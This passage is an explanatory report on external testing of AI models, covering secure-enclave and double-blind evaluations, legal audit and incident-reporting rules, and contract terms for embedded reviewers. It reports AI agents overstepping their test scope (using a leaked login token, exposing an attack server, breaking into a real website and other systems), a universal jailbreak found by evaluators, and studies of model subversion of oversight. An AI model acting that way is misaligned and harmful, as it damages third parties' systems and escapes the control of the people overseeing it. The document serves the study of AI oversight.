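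A hash is only informative if someone knows what software produced it. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the software from public source code and get the same hash. But attestation only proves which code is running, not that the code is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote logins. Its hash would be correct, but an administrator could log in afterwards and change the code. Both parties therefore have to read the code before they approve it.

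This is awkward when the code itself is secret. The program that runs a company's model contains trade secrets, and the evaluator's program may reveal its methods. Trask and colleagues therefore let each party black out parts of its code. Even secret code is built from elementary operations that are not secret, such as adding two lists of numbers. The parties agree on a list of operations that cannot send data out of the enclave, and software checks that the hidden passages use nothing else. The evaluator can then be confident that the hidden code will not send the test questions anywhere, without learning how the model works.

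### The double-blind pilot of August 2026

On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in this way. OpenMined supplied PySyft, the software that manages the exchange of code and approvals.

There were two evaluators. AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts came from a reserve set that no model had ever processed and covered subjects including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

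The procedure that Trask and colleagues describe has seven steps:

1. The company gathers the model's weights and the code that runs it, while the evaluator gathers its prompts and analysis code. They confirm that they want to work together.
2. One of them rents and starts the enclave. This party can switch the enclave off but gets no other special power over it.
3. Each party asks the enclave for its signed hash, to check which software it is running.
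4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, the parties exchange mock versions of the model and the test. They can skip this when the model uses a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its private material and its code, with any secret passages blacked out.
6. Each party reads the other's code, receives proof that the hidden passages use only permitted operations, and approves the code or refuses.
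7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the results to whichever party they have chosen.

In the pilot, the enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with a single Nvidia H100, a GPU (the type of chip that does most of the calculation for AI models). AVERI encrypted each prompt (which might ask, for example, how to make a nerve agent) before sending it. Gemini produced a reply inside the enclave, which AVERI decrypted and its staff graded. Google could not see the prompts or the replies, and AVERI could not see the weights. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* confirms that the same was true of the Singapore institute's test.

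*Double Blind Evals* gives no safety scores for Gemini, so the pilot is evidence about the method only.

### Where the pilot fell short of its design

Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not colluding, which is easiest to believe when the cloud provider has no interest in the outcome. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge that Google's part in the verification means the evaluator has to trust Google more.

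The check on hidden code was also incomplete. Google's software for running Gemini included proprietary operations that were too difficult to replace for the project, so AVERI could not inspect all the code or confirm that it used only permitted operations. Google told AVERI this, and AVERI accepted the set-up. Outsiders also could not rebuild Google's enclave software and get an identical copy, because each build uses private signing keys.

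These gaps matter more for cheating than for accidental leaks. An engineer who forgot to turn off logging on Google's ordinary servers would not have captured AVERI's prompts, because those servers never had them in readable form. But the uninspected code is a weakness if a company deliberately builds a way to extract the prompts. Using a different cloud provider and an independent verifier would fix part of this.

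The evaluator also needs to know whether the model in the enclave is the one customers use. Attestation can show that the approved code ran on the weights the company supplied, but the company could have supplied a better-behaved version. To rule this out, the enclave would have to record a hash of the weights, and the company would have to prove that its public service runs weights with the same hash. Otherwise the evaluator has to trust the company that the models match, as in an ordinary API test.

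### The 2024 trial

OpenMined had tried a similar procedure in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes that test, which used nothing secret. GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, took the place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of a public biology dataset took the place of the institute's confidential questions. The evaluator could also see the model's whole design, which a company would not normally allow. The 2026 pilot's main advance was that both sides brought material they wanted to protect.

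The older trial was better in one respect, because neither the company nor the evaluator was vouching for the machine. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud, and Microsoft and Nvidia provided the attestation services.

The 2024 team also timed the work, which took 28 minutes and 3 seconds from writing and approving the computation to getting the result, with everyone on the same call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the result took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, about 4%. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Two years later, Trask and colleagues still considered legal agreements and code review the main bottleneck. Participants in the 2024 trial wanted something like the padlock icon in a web browser, which lets users see that a connection is secure without reading the certificates.

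Approval time is a bigger problem for exploratory work than for a fixed list of prompts, which needs one approval. A researcher trying to find out what an activation represents may change the code 20 times in a day. At 27 minutes per approval, those changes would require nine hours of meetings.

### Activations and very large models

The August pilot returned only text, so it was a black-box test with unusually good secrecy. It could not have included the experiments Apollo Research wants, in which evaluators suppress a model's awareness of being tested.

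Another project has shown that evaluators can read activations inside an enclave. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran the open-weight model GLM-5.1 (about 744 billion parameters) on eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and read its activations with vllm-lens, a free tool from the UK institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (2026) that the enclave made this 33% to 38% slower. They work for Tinfoil, whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have an interest in the result, but they explain in detail what causes the delay.

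To produce one token, a GPU performs hundreds of operations. Normally the software records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction for each token. But vllm-lens has to copy out the activations as each layer runs, which it cannot do during a replay. The computer's main processor therefore has to send the GPU each instruction separately. In an enclave the traffic between them is encrypted, so every extra message adds a delay. The timings separate the two effects:

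| How the model ran | Without an enclave | In an enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| With replay | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
| Without replay | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Without replay, reading activations | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1, the increase was 6.7% with replay and 33.4% when reading activations. The survey *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes separate H100 tests in which encrypted transfers were also the main cause of delay. Trask and colleagues put their own system's overhead below 5%, but they took that figure from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than measuring it in the pilot.

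A reviewer would notice a bigger slowdown than the percentages suggest. Reading activations in an enclave takes 2.168 seconds, nearly five times the 0.445 seconds of ordinary use. Most of the increase comes from turning off replay, which would slow the reviewer down on any machine. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect a better version of the tool to keep replay on for the layers nobody is reading. Even the current version is fast enough for a study of a few thousand prompts.

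It is less clear whether the method will work for the largest models. The pilot used a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, which can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. A model with two trillion weights would need at least 25 such GPUs. In Pour Demain's test, eight GPUs worked together in an enclave. Clusters of many machines are the next step for Trask and colleagues. The 2024 team warned that in a large cluster, the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal details of a model's design even if the messages are encrypted.

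So reading activations in an enclave is practical, at least for a model that fits on eight GPUs. But because GLM-5.1 is public, the test could not show whether the controls would stop a determined reviewer from extracting a secret model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. A trial on a closed model would be the obvious way to start narrowing that gap for activations.

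### Which threats the safeguards stop

An enclave deals with only some of the ways a review can go wrong. In May 2026, a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, published a broader list of them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert based it on three workshops and other consultations with 39 experts, including people from AI companies. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models.

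The taskforce identified seven threats. An attacker could steal a model, either by copying its weights or by training an imitation on its replies (distillation). An attacker could also tamper with the model, find a jailbreak, or learn enough about how the company trained it to build a similar one. The other threats are accidental exposure, stolen login details, and access that stays open after the review ends.

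For each type of access, the taskforce rated these threats low, medium or high. Permission to change a model's internals came out the most dangerous overall, with high ratings for tampering and jailbreaks. Ordinary queries were among the least dangerous but still rated high for jailbreaks and medium for theft. The ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

The taskforce's high theft rating for reading internals covers both weights and activations. The main danger it lists is someone copying the weights directly. An interface that returns one layer's activations does not allow that, although a patient attacker might infer some of the weights from enough responses. A company that cited the rating as a reason to refuse such an interface would be relying on a risk that comes mostly from direct access to the weights.

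The taskforce also recommends controls for each threat. It does not list the tests that each control would prevent, but many of these follow from how the tests work:

| Safeguard | Threat it reduces | Tests it prevents or hinders |
|---|---|---|
| Enclave with no export of weights | Theft by copying | Exploratory work with code that nobody has approved yet |
| Limits on API use | Distillation | Searches for rare behaviour, which need many samples |
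| Company review of queries | Distillation and misuse | Tests with secret questions |
| Fine-tuning in an isolated copy | Tampering with the public model | Very few, since the reviewer can still change the copy |
| Access that expires automatically | Stolen or forgotten accounts | Repeat tests after an update, unless the company renews access |

The taskforce wants companies to check reviewers' queries for suspicious patterns, which conflicts with double-blind testing. In the August pilot, Google could not read the queries. A dishonest evaluator could use that secrecy to collect replies for distillation. The parties could prevent this by writing a limit on the number and length of replies into the approved code. An evaluator with 1,000 prompts does not need a million replies, and Google could enforce the limit without reading any of them.

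Most discussion of secure access has focused on protecting the company's secrets. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators need privacy too, because without it their independence and results are hard to trust. The RUSI controls protect the company's privacy more than the evaluators'.

More broadly, the taskforce recommends agreeing on common terms for levels of access, setting shared standards for granting, monitoring and ending access, and using reports of real incidents to correct the risk ratings. Evaluators should ask only for the access their test requires, and companies should make it technically difficult to take more. RUSI's summary also urges companies not to let security concerns get in the way of evaluations that are critical to safety.

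### When the model leaves the test

RUSI's taskforce mainly considered what people might do with access to a model. On 4 August, OpenAI (2026) described two incidents from that summer that involved what models themselves did during outside tests. It described these separately from the Hugging Face break-in.

The UK institute began a cybersecurity test on 25 July in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network. It turned off the filters on cyberattacks to measure the models' full ability, and it gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would. The instructions listed the systems the agents could attack and several they could not, but did not specify how they were allowed to use the internet. The institute found 19 cases of agents going beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the rest another company's models.

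In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol used a login token that another agent had left in public view and registered accounts with outside services. In the other, it made a server containing attack code reachable from the public internet. The attack did not work. The institute noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour.

The other incident occurred at Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities. Its test was supposed to have no internet connection, but someone had misconfigured it. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. The model, which had been told it was offline, broke into the real site and used login details it found there.

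In response, OpenAI promised to review how it identifies risky evaluations and agrees on their scope, and how it handles requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. The review would also cover isolation, login details, monitoring, the conditions for stopping a test, and how quickly evaluators report an incident. UK AISI published an update on 1 October about security changes to its own evaluations and the work that remained.

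An enclave would probably not have prevented either incident, because both models already had an internet connection. Trask and colleagues speculate that attestation could one day shut down a test if a model altered its surroundings, but neither model needed to alter the software around it to get online. Attestation would have confirmed that Irregular's faulty set-up was running as configured.

Better isolation would not have limited Irregular's test, which was meant to run offline. The UK institute has a harder choice, because without internet access it cannot measure how well an agent finds its own tools. It could offer a local copy of common tools, which would preserve much of the test but make the agent's search easier than a real attacker's. Clear rules on internet use would not rule out any test, but they only help if the model follows them. For an agent with its filters off, the evaluator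 also needs a monitor that can cut the connection as soon as the agent contacts a system outside the test.

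## What the law requires companies to open

A secure testing method is useful only if the company agrees to the test or the law requires it, and at the end of 2026 the law requires very little. Reviewers in the United States are entitled to see only what the public sees, mainly the safety documents that the largest developers must publish. They have to ask the company for anything else, such as a few extra days with a model or access to its activations. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. The European Commission can demand access to a model, but an independent reviewer cannot.

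### The laws and the companies they cover

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024 and published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI a year later. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and the AI law database AGORA has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026. In July, Illinois enacted SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The FRONTIER Act, a bill still in Congress, would set national rules.

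| | Main companies covered | Outside review | Who receives the results | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models on the EU market | The Commission can examine a model or appoint experts to do so | The Commission | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
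| California SB 53 | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | None required, but the company must disclose what it used | The public, and the state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | The public, and the Department of Financial Services | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
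| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Annual audit of compliance | The public and the state, both with redactions | January 2027, with audits from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Frontier developers with at least $1 billion of AI spending and revenue above $50 million over three years | Annual audit of compliance, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies | The public, the Commerce Department and the Attorney General | About a year after enactment | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for breaching an emergency order |

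The state laws define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out that the laws do not cover a business that only uses such a model or builds a product on it. A reviewer examining a bank's chatbot therefore cannot use these laws against the bank.

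### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act as adopted, the Commission can require a developer to hand over documents about a general-purpose model. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code. That wording seems broad enough to include weights and activations, although the provision does not name them. The Commission could fine a company with €20 billion in turnover up to €600 million for refusing.

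This is the strongest power of access in any of these laws, but only the Commission and any outside evaluators it appoints can use it.

The code of practice helps evaluators more directly, but only at companies that sign it. Signatories must ensure that qualified independent evaluators get adequate access, information and time, according to AVERI, the non-profit that tested Gemini in the double-blind pilot. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* cites AVERI's summary of the code. Evaluators can quote this promise in negotiations but cannot enforce it.

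### Published promises in California and New York

In both states, a large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it handles catastrophic risk. The laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime largely unsupervised, or escaped control. With each new frontier model, the developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and state how far outside evaluators were involved.

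A company could apparently satisfy that last requirement by reporting that no outsiders were involved. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but neither state sets a minimum amount of outside testing. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts of New York's law included a third-party audit, which lawmakers later dropped.

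However, both laws require the company to comply with its own framework. If the company promises in its framework that an outside group will test whether every new model can help with biological weapons, skipping the test violates the law. The same promise in a blog post would carry much less legal weight. Reviewers should therefore check the framework for specific commitments before asking for access, and those negotiating a long-term arrangement should try to get it written into the framework.

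Reviewers cannot sue over a broken commitment, because only the state attorney general can seek the penalties. Large developers send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, but reviewers cannot get these summaries through public records laws. Companies may also redact the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

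New York may add more detail later. DWT notes that the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, while the California agency has no comparable power.

### What Illinois means by an audit

Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says SB 315 goes significantly further than the California and New York laws because it requires an independent audit. From January 2028, or 90 days after first meeting the size threshold if that is later, a large developer must hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with one section of the law, which requires it to follow a published framework, issue transparency reports and avoid misleading statements about risk.

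The audit checks whether the company kept its promises, but does little to test whether those promises were good enough. Suppose a framework commits the company to asking each new model 200 questions about pathogens, and to adding filters if the model answers more than 20% correctly. The auditor can check that staff asked all 200 questions, scored the answers honestly and added filters when a model scored 35%. But the law does not require the auditor to judge whether 200 questions are enough or whether 20% is a safe limit. The auditor also has less to check if the company's framework is vague.

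The law gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. This provision does not mention weights or activations. An auditor could argue that checking a promise about a filter requires testing the filter, and that checking a promise to monitor activations requires seeing some of them. A company could reply that "materials" means documents. The argument for access to internals is strongest when the framework includes a claim about them.

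The company can also require the auditor to work on its premises, and can restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. This protects secrets but makes a complicated audit harder. The audit report has to describe the methods and the nature of the information reviewed, so the auditor can record there any restriction that affected the work.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state also receives the redacted copy. The company makes the redactions, so officials may be unable to check the passages it considers most sensitive. The company must keep the full version for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years.

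The company chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee cannot depend on the findings. An auditor who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. MINT Research reports two alternatives raised by AVERI's director, Miles Brundage. The industry could pay into a common fund, or companies could pay for audits without choosing the auditor. AVERI, which endorsed the Illinois legislation, does not take cash from frontier AI companies but accepts free use of their models.

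Carly Tryens, also of AVERI, complains that laws like this require security and privacy in audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them. Tryens wants lawmakers to require deep, secure access. The Illinois law, for example, would allow a company to use an enclave but does not require it.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it in September as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee session in September to add rules on containing models to the bill, following the Hugging Face break-in. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none of the 11 AI bills that committees had approved that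 summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, includes an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could see "materials, records, personnel, systems" and any other information reasonably necessary. The word "systems" would give an auditor a much better argument for testing a model or its safeguards directly, though the bill does not promise access to activations.

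It would also cover some companies that state laws do not. A new developer that had spent $2 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would be too small for an Illinois audit but large enough for a federal one.

Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. The organisation would judge whether the company's framework, governance and safeguards were adequate, and would report to the government and the company at the same time, at least every six months. In the pathogen example, it could object that a 20% limit was too high.

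Verifiers would judge a model by whether its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is hard to measure, and two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill gives verifiers a reason to be strict. They would lose their licence if models they had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless they had reported the problem and recommended a suitable fix that the company failed to make. Any security restrictions on a verifier would have to be narrowly tailored, and the verifier would have to report any important limit on its access.

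According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, a verifier who decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have to notify the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use, and violating the suspension would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

The bill would replace much of the state legislation. It would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risks, and the summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. DWT notes that an executive order by President Trump also directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, and thinks the New York and California laws could be prime targets. The Illinois audit requirement may therefore not survive until 2028.

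### Incidents that companies do not have to report

All three states require frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident". California allows 15 days from discovery. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The public can report incidents too, but officials only have to review developers' reports.

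The deadlines are much stricter than the definition. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only California's law was in force, and Goyal and colleagues note that the break-in did not trigger a mandatory report under it. The definition has four parts:

| Reportable under SB 53 | Hugging Face break-in | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with a model's weights that causes death or injury | No known death or injury | Drops the death or injury condition |
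| Harm from a catastrophic risk | No known harm near 50 casualties or $1 billion | Much the same |
| Loss of control that causes death or injury | No known death or injury | Drops the death or injury condition |
| A model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Happened during an evaluation | Much the same |

The fourth part is the most debatable. The law excludes deception during an evaluation only if the evaluation was "designed to elicit this behavior", and a hacking test may not be designed to make a model deceive its developer. But the state would also have to show that the agents had deceived OpenAI and their behaviour indicated a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

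California's lawmakers deliberately narrowed the definition. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm. This spares companies from reporting minor failures, but the state may not hear about a serious failure that happened to hurt nobody. New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so their shorter deadlines would not have helped. Under the FRONTIER Act, the break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control, although the bill does not define that term.

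In a second case, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reported that the government did not hear about the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Minor effects would not meet California's thresholds for death, injury or catastrophic harm. If OpenAI had reported the breach to California, the report would have gone to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets the state share such reports with its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but does not mention foreign governments. The incident-reporting rules in all three state laws and the FRONTIER Act do not require companies to tell a system's owner when a model has broken into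 it. Such a requirement would be useful, because the owner may need to fix the security flaw or warn people whose data was exposed.

Because of these gaps, SB 53 did not require an earlier warning. OpenAI's failure to give one voluntarily has a separate explanation, which depends partly on when it discovered the breach. The reporting periods start only once a company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may not owe a report for months.

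Outside reviewers will learn little from the reports companies file, because these are exempt from public records laws in all three states. California will produce anonymised annual summaries from January 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Staff may sometimes be a better source. California and Illinois protect employees who handle these risks when they tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger. An outside reviewer who discovers the same danger may not be covered, because the protection is for employees. New York dropped its proposed whistleblower protections, according to MultiState.

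### Government testing remains voluntary

None of the state laws requires a company to let a government institute test a model before release, or to wait for the results. Two cases from 2026 illustrate this.

In April the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was unusually good at cyberattacks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute's experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards across many different requests. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks for cyberattacks. The institute could not run the tests needed to verify this, and OpenAI released the model anyway. Transformer does not say what prevented the tests.

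OpenAI went ahead, then, because it had its own evidence of a fix. That evidence is relevant, but blocking known jailbreaks does not show how long an expert would need to find a new one. Transformer acknowledges that the new safeguards may have been sound, and that OpenAI could also monitor requests and ban suspicious users, but objects that the public had only the company's word for it. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk gives that word some legal weight, but the ban exempts statements that are reasonable and made in good faith, which can include a mistaken claim that a fix works.

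In September, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to the same institute. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) gives no reason for the decision, but says it raised fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review frontier models. On the day of the report, Anthropic said it would give "wide-ranging access" to a private institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI. But this let Anthropic choose its reviewer, and a private group may not be able to replace a government institute whose tests use classified information.

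The US government's reviews are voluntary too, and outsiders have had trouble finding out what they involve. The Trump administration declined to publish its voluntary security framework for AI. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the administration to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

A company could bind itself to government testing by promising it in its published framework. If Anthropic's framework had said that the UK institute would test every new model, Anthropic would have broken California law by refusing a test. Even then, the company could change the framework, as long as it published the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

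## Agreeing the terms of a review

Outside reviewers have few legal rights, so most of what they can see and publish depends on a contract with the company. These contracts drew public attention in September 2026, when leading developers offered to try embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside a company with access close to an employee's. The companies also promised that these reviewers would be free to publish, and the two sides then had to agree on what "free to publish" meant.

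### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted embedded evaluators to have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", meaning that the company could not change, delay or block what they publish. Days later OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026).

The letter that Geoffrey Hinton backed, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), came out on 18 September with more than 100 signatures. The forum is a group of twelve organisations that work on evaluating AI. The signatories set five conditions:

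- Reviewers should have full editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. No leading AI company should own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should take in several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Reviewers should be able to publish their methods, their findings and the terms they worked under. The company should have only a limited time to request redactions, and only to protect critical interests such as intellectual property, privacy and security.
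- Companies should not retaliate against reviewers for unflattering findings, and reviewers should be confident of keeping their funding.
- Reviewers should have the same access as senior staff who do similar risk assessments, including candid one-on-one conversations with employees.

Four days later, OpenAI published its own principles for outside assessments, which give the company time to fix problems before reviewers publish (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible when a finding describes a working attack, but it needs an end date. Otherwise, the company could block a report by never finishing the fix.

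In October Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, adds that both wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that reviewers it had worked with before decide for themselves what to publish, but it keeps the right to approve reports by firms still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied seeking the right to approve entire reports. It said that it usually cuts confidential details and that reviewers may tell readers about any large cuts.

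The two people were anonymous, and negotiators often start with demands they later drop, but Anthropic's reply confirms part of the story. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, and Amodei had said reviewers should be free of that. OpenAI's November agreements came closer to the September promises but left the company considerable power over what the public will read.

### What the contract has to settle

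| Clause | Company's interest | Reviewer's interest | Workable compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions in scope | A review with clear limits | Freedom to follow up on surprises | Name the claims to test, and let the reviewer add questions |
| Records and staff | Keeping unrelated secrets out of reach | Evidence the company did not pick | Provide a full index of records, and let the reviewer publish any refusals |
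| Time on site | Little disruption | Time to repeat and extend tests | Start with a short pilot, with the follow-up already agreed |
| Choice of reviewer | Competent, discreet people | No exclusion of critics | Allow the company to reject individuals for stated security reasons |
| Payment | A predictable cost | Income that survives a harsh report | Fix the fee in advance, or use outside funding |
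| Confidentiality | Protection of trade secrets | Freedom to describe the work | List the kinds of secret covered, with an end date |
| Redaction | Removal of secrets | A report that still supports its conclusions | Allow narrow grounds and a deadline, and mark every cut |
| Disagreements | A private settlement | A decision by someone with no stake in the report | Appeal to the board, then to a neutral expert |

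### Scope, records and time

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes one way to limit a review without making it ineffective. The company under review states its safety claims, and the reviewer tries to verify or disprove them. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI covers four claims about subversion, which includes attempts by a model to undermine the methods that keep it under control. In these claims, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI says that training did not encourage subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

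A single confirmed attempt would disprove the claim about internal use. Finding no attempts supports the claim only if OpenAI's monitors would have caught one, so Apollo has to assess the monitoring too. Under this approach, a company may offer only claims it can easily defend, so the reviewer should help write them, or set priorities independently, as METR will within one large training run at OpenAI.

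Access to records raises a similar selection problem. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes access to a handful of models, their raw chains of thought, a large number of transcripts and "select" internal evaluations. Suppose a company has 40 internal evaluations, four of which gave worrying results, and shows a reviewer ten. The company can leave out all four if it picks the ten, but a reviewer who picks ten at random from a full list of titles has about a 70% chance of including at least one of them. A company could usually share that list, since it reveals much less than the evaluations do.

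Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how the refusals affected the conclusions. This gives OpenAI a reason to grant any request it couldn't defend refusing in public.

Apollo's agreement has a separate rule for interviews with staff. Apollo can publish what staff say only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or careless remark. But if an engineer says the team skipped a round of tests, Apollo has to find other evidence or get OpenAI to confirm it before publishing the claim.

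Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December, and a team of six from Apollo has four months. Six weeks is longer than the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues set as a minimum, although the period includes Christmas and New Year. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI may therefore see the pilot's report before committing to the broader assessment, which gives Transluce a reason not to offend it. Agreeing on both reviews at the start would have removed that reason.

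### Choosing and paying the reviewer

OpenAI has to approve each Transluce employee who joins the pilot and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds for rejecting someone, but a company could use them as a pretext to keep out a critic. That would be harder if the company had to give its reasons in writing and the reviewer could publish how many people the company had rejected.

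Transluce and its staff take no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Anthropic chose a paid arrangement with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). But Anthropic says that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026).

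Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI. If that work includes significant business with Anthropic, the arrangement fails the letter's first condition. An evaluator with a large consulting practice could lose more than its evaluation fee if it writes a harsh report.

OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. But the testers, like the auditors in Illinois, can still hope for another contract.

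### Confidentiality and redaction

*Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) includes excerpts from OpenAI's contracts with outside testers. The excerpts define confidential information broadly, to include what the tester learns about the company, the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. Testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish. Results from a model that is still unreleased are confidential, so a tester who found a serious danger would need OpenAI's permission to warn the public before the launch. In one excerpt, the duty of confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets.

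Keeping the terms of a review secret does little to protect a company from its rivals, and it prevents readers from learning what the reviewer could not do. Transluce and Apollo have both described their terms publicly, so OpenAI evidently does not require embedded reviewers to keep them secret.

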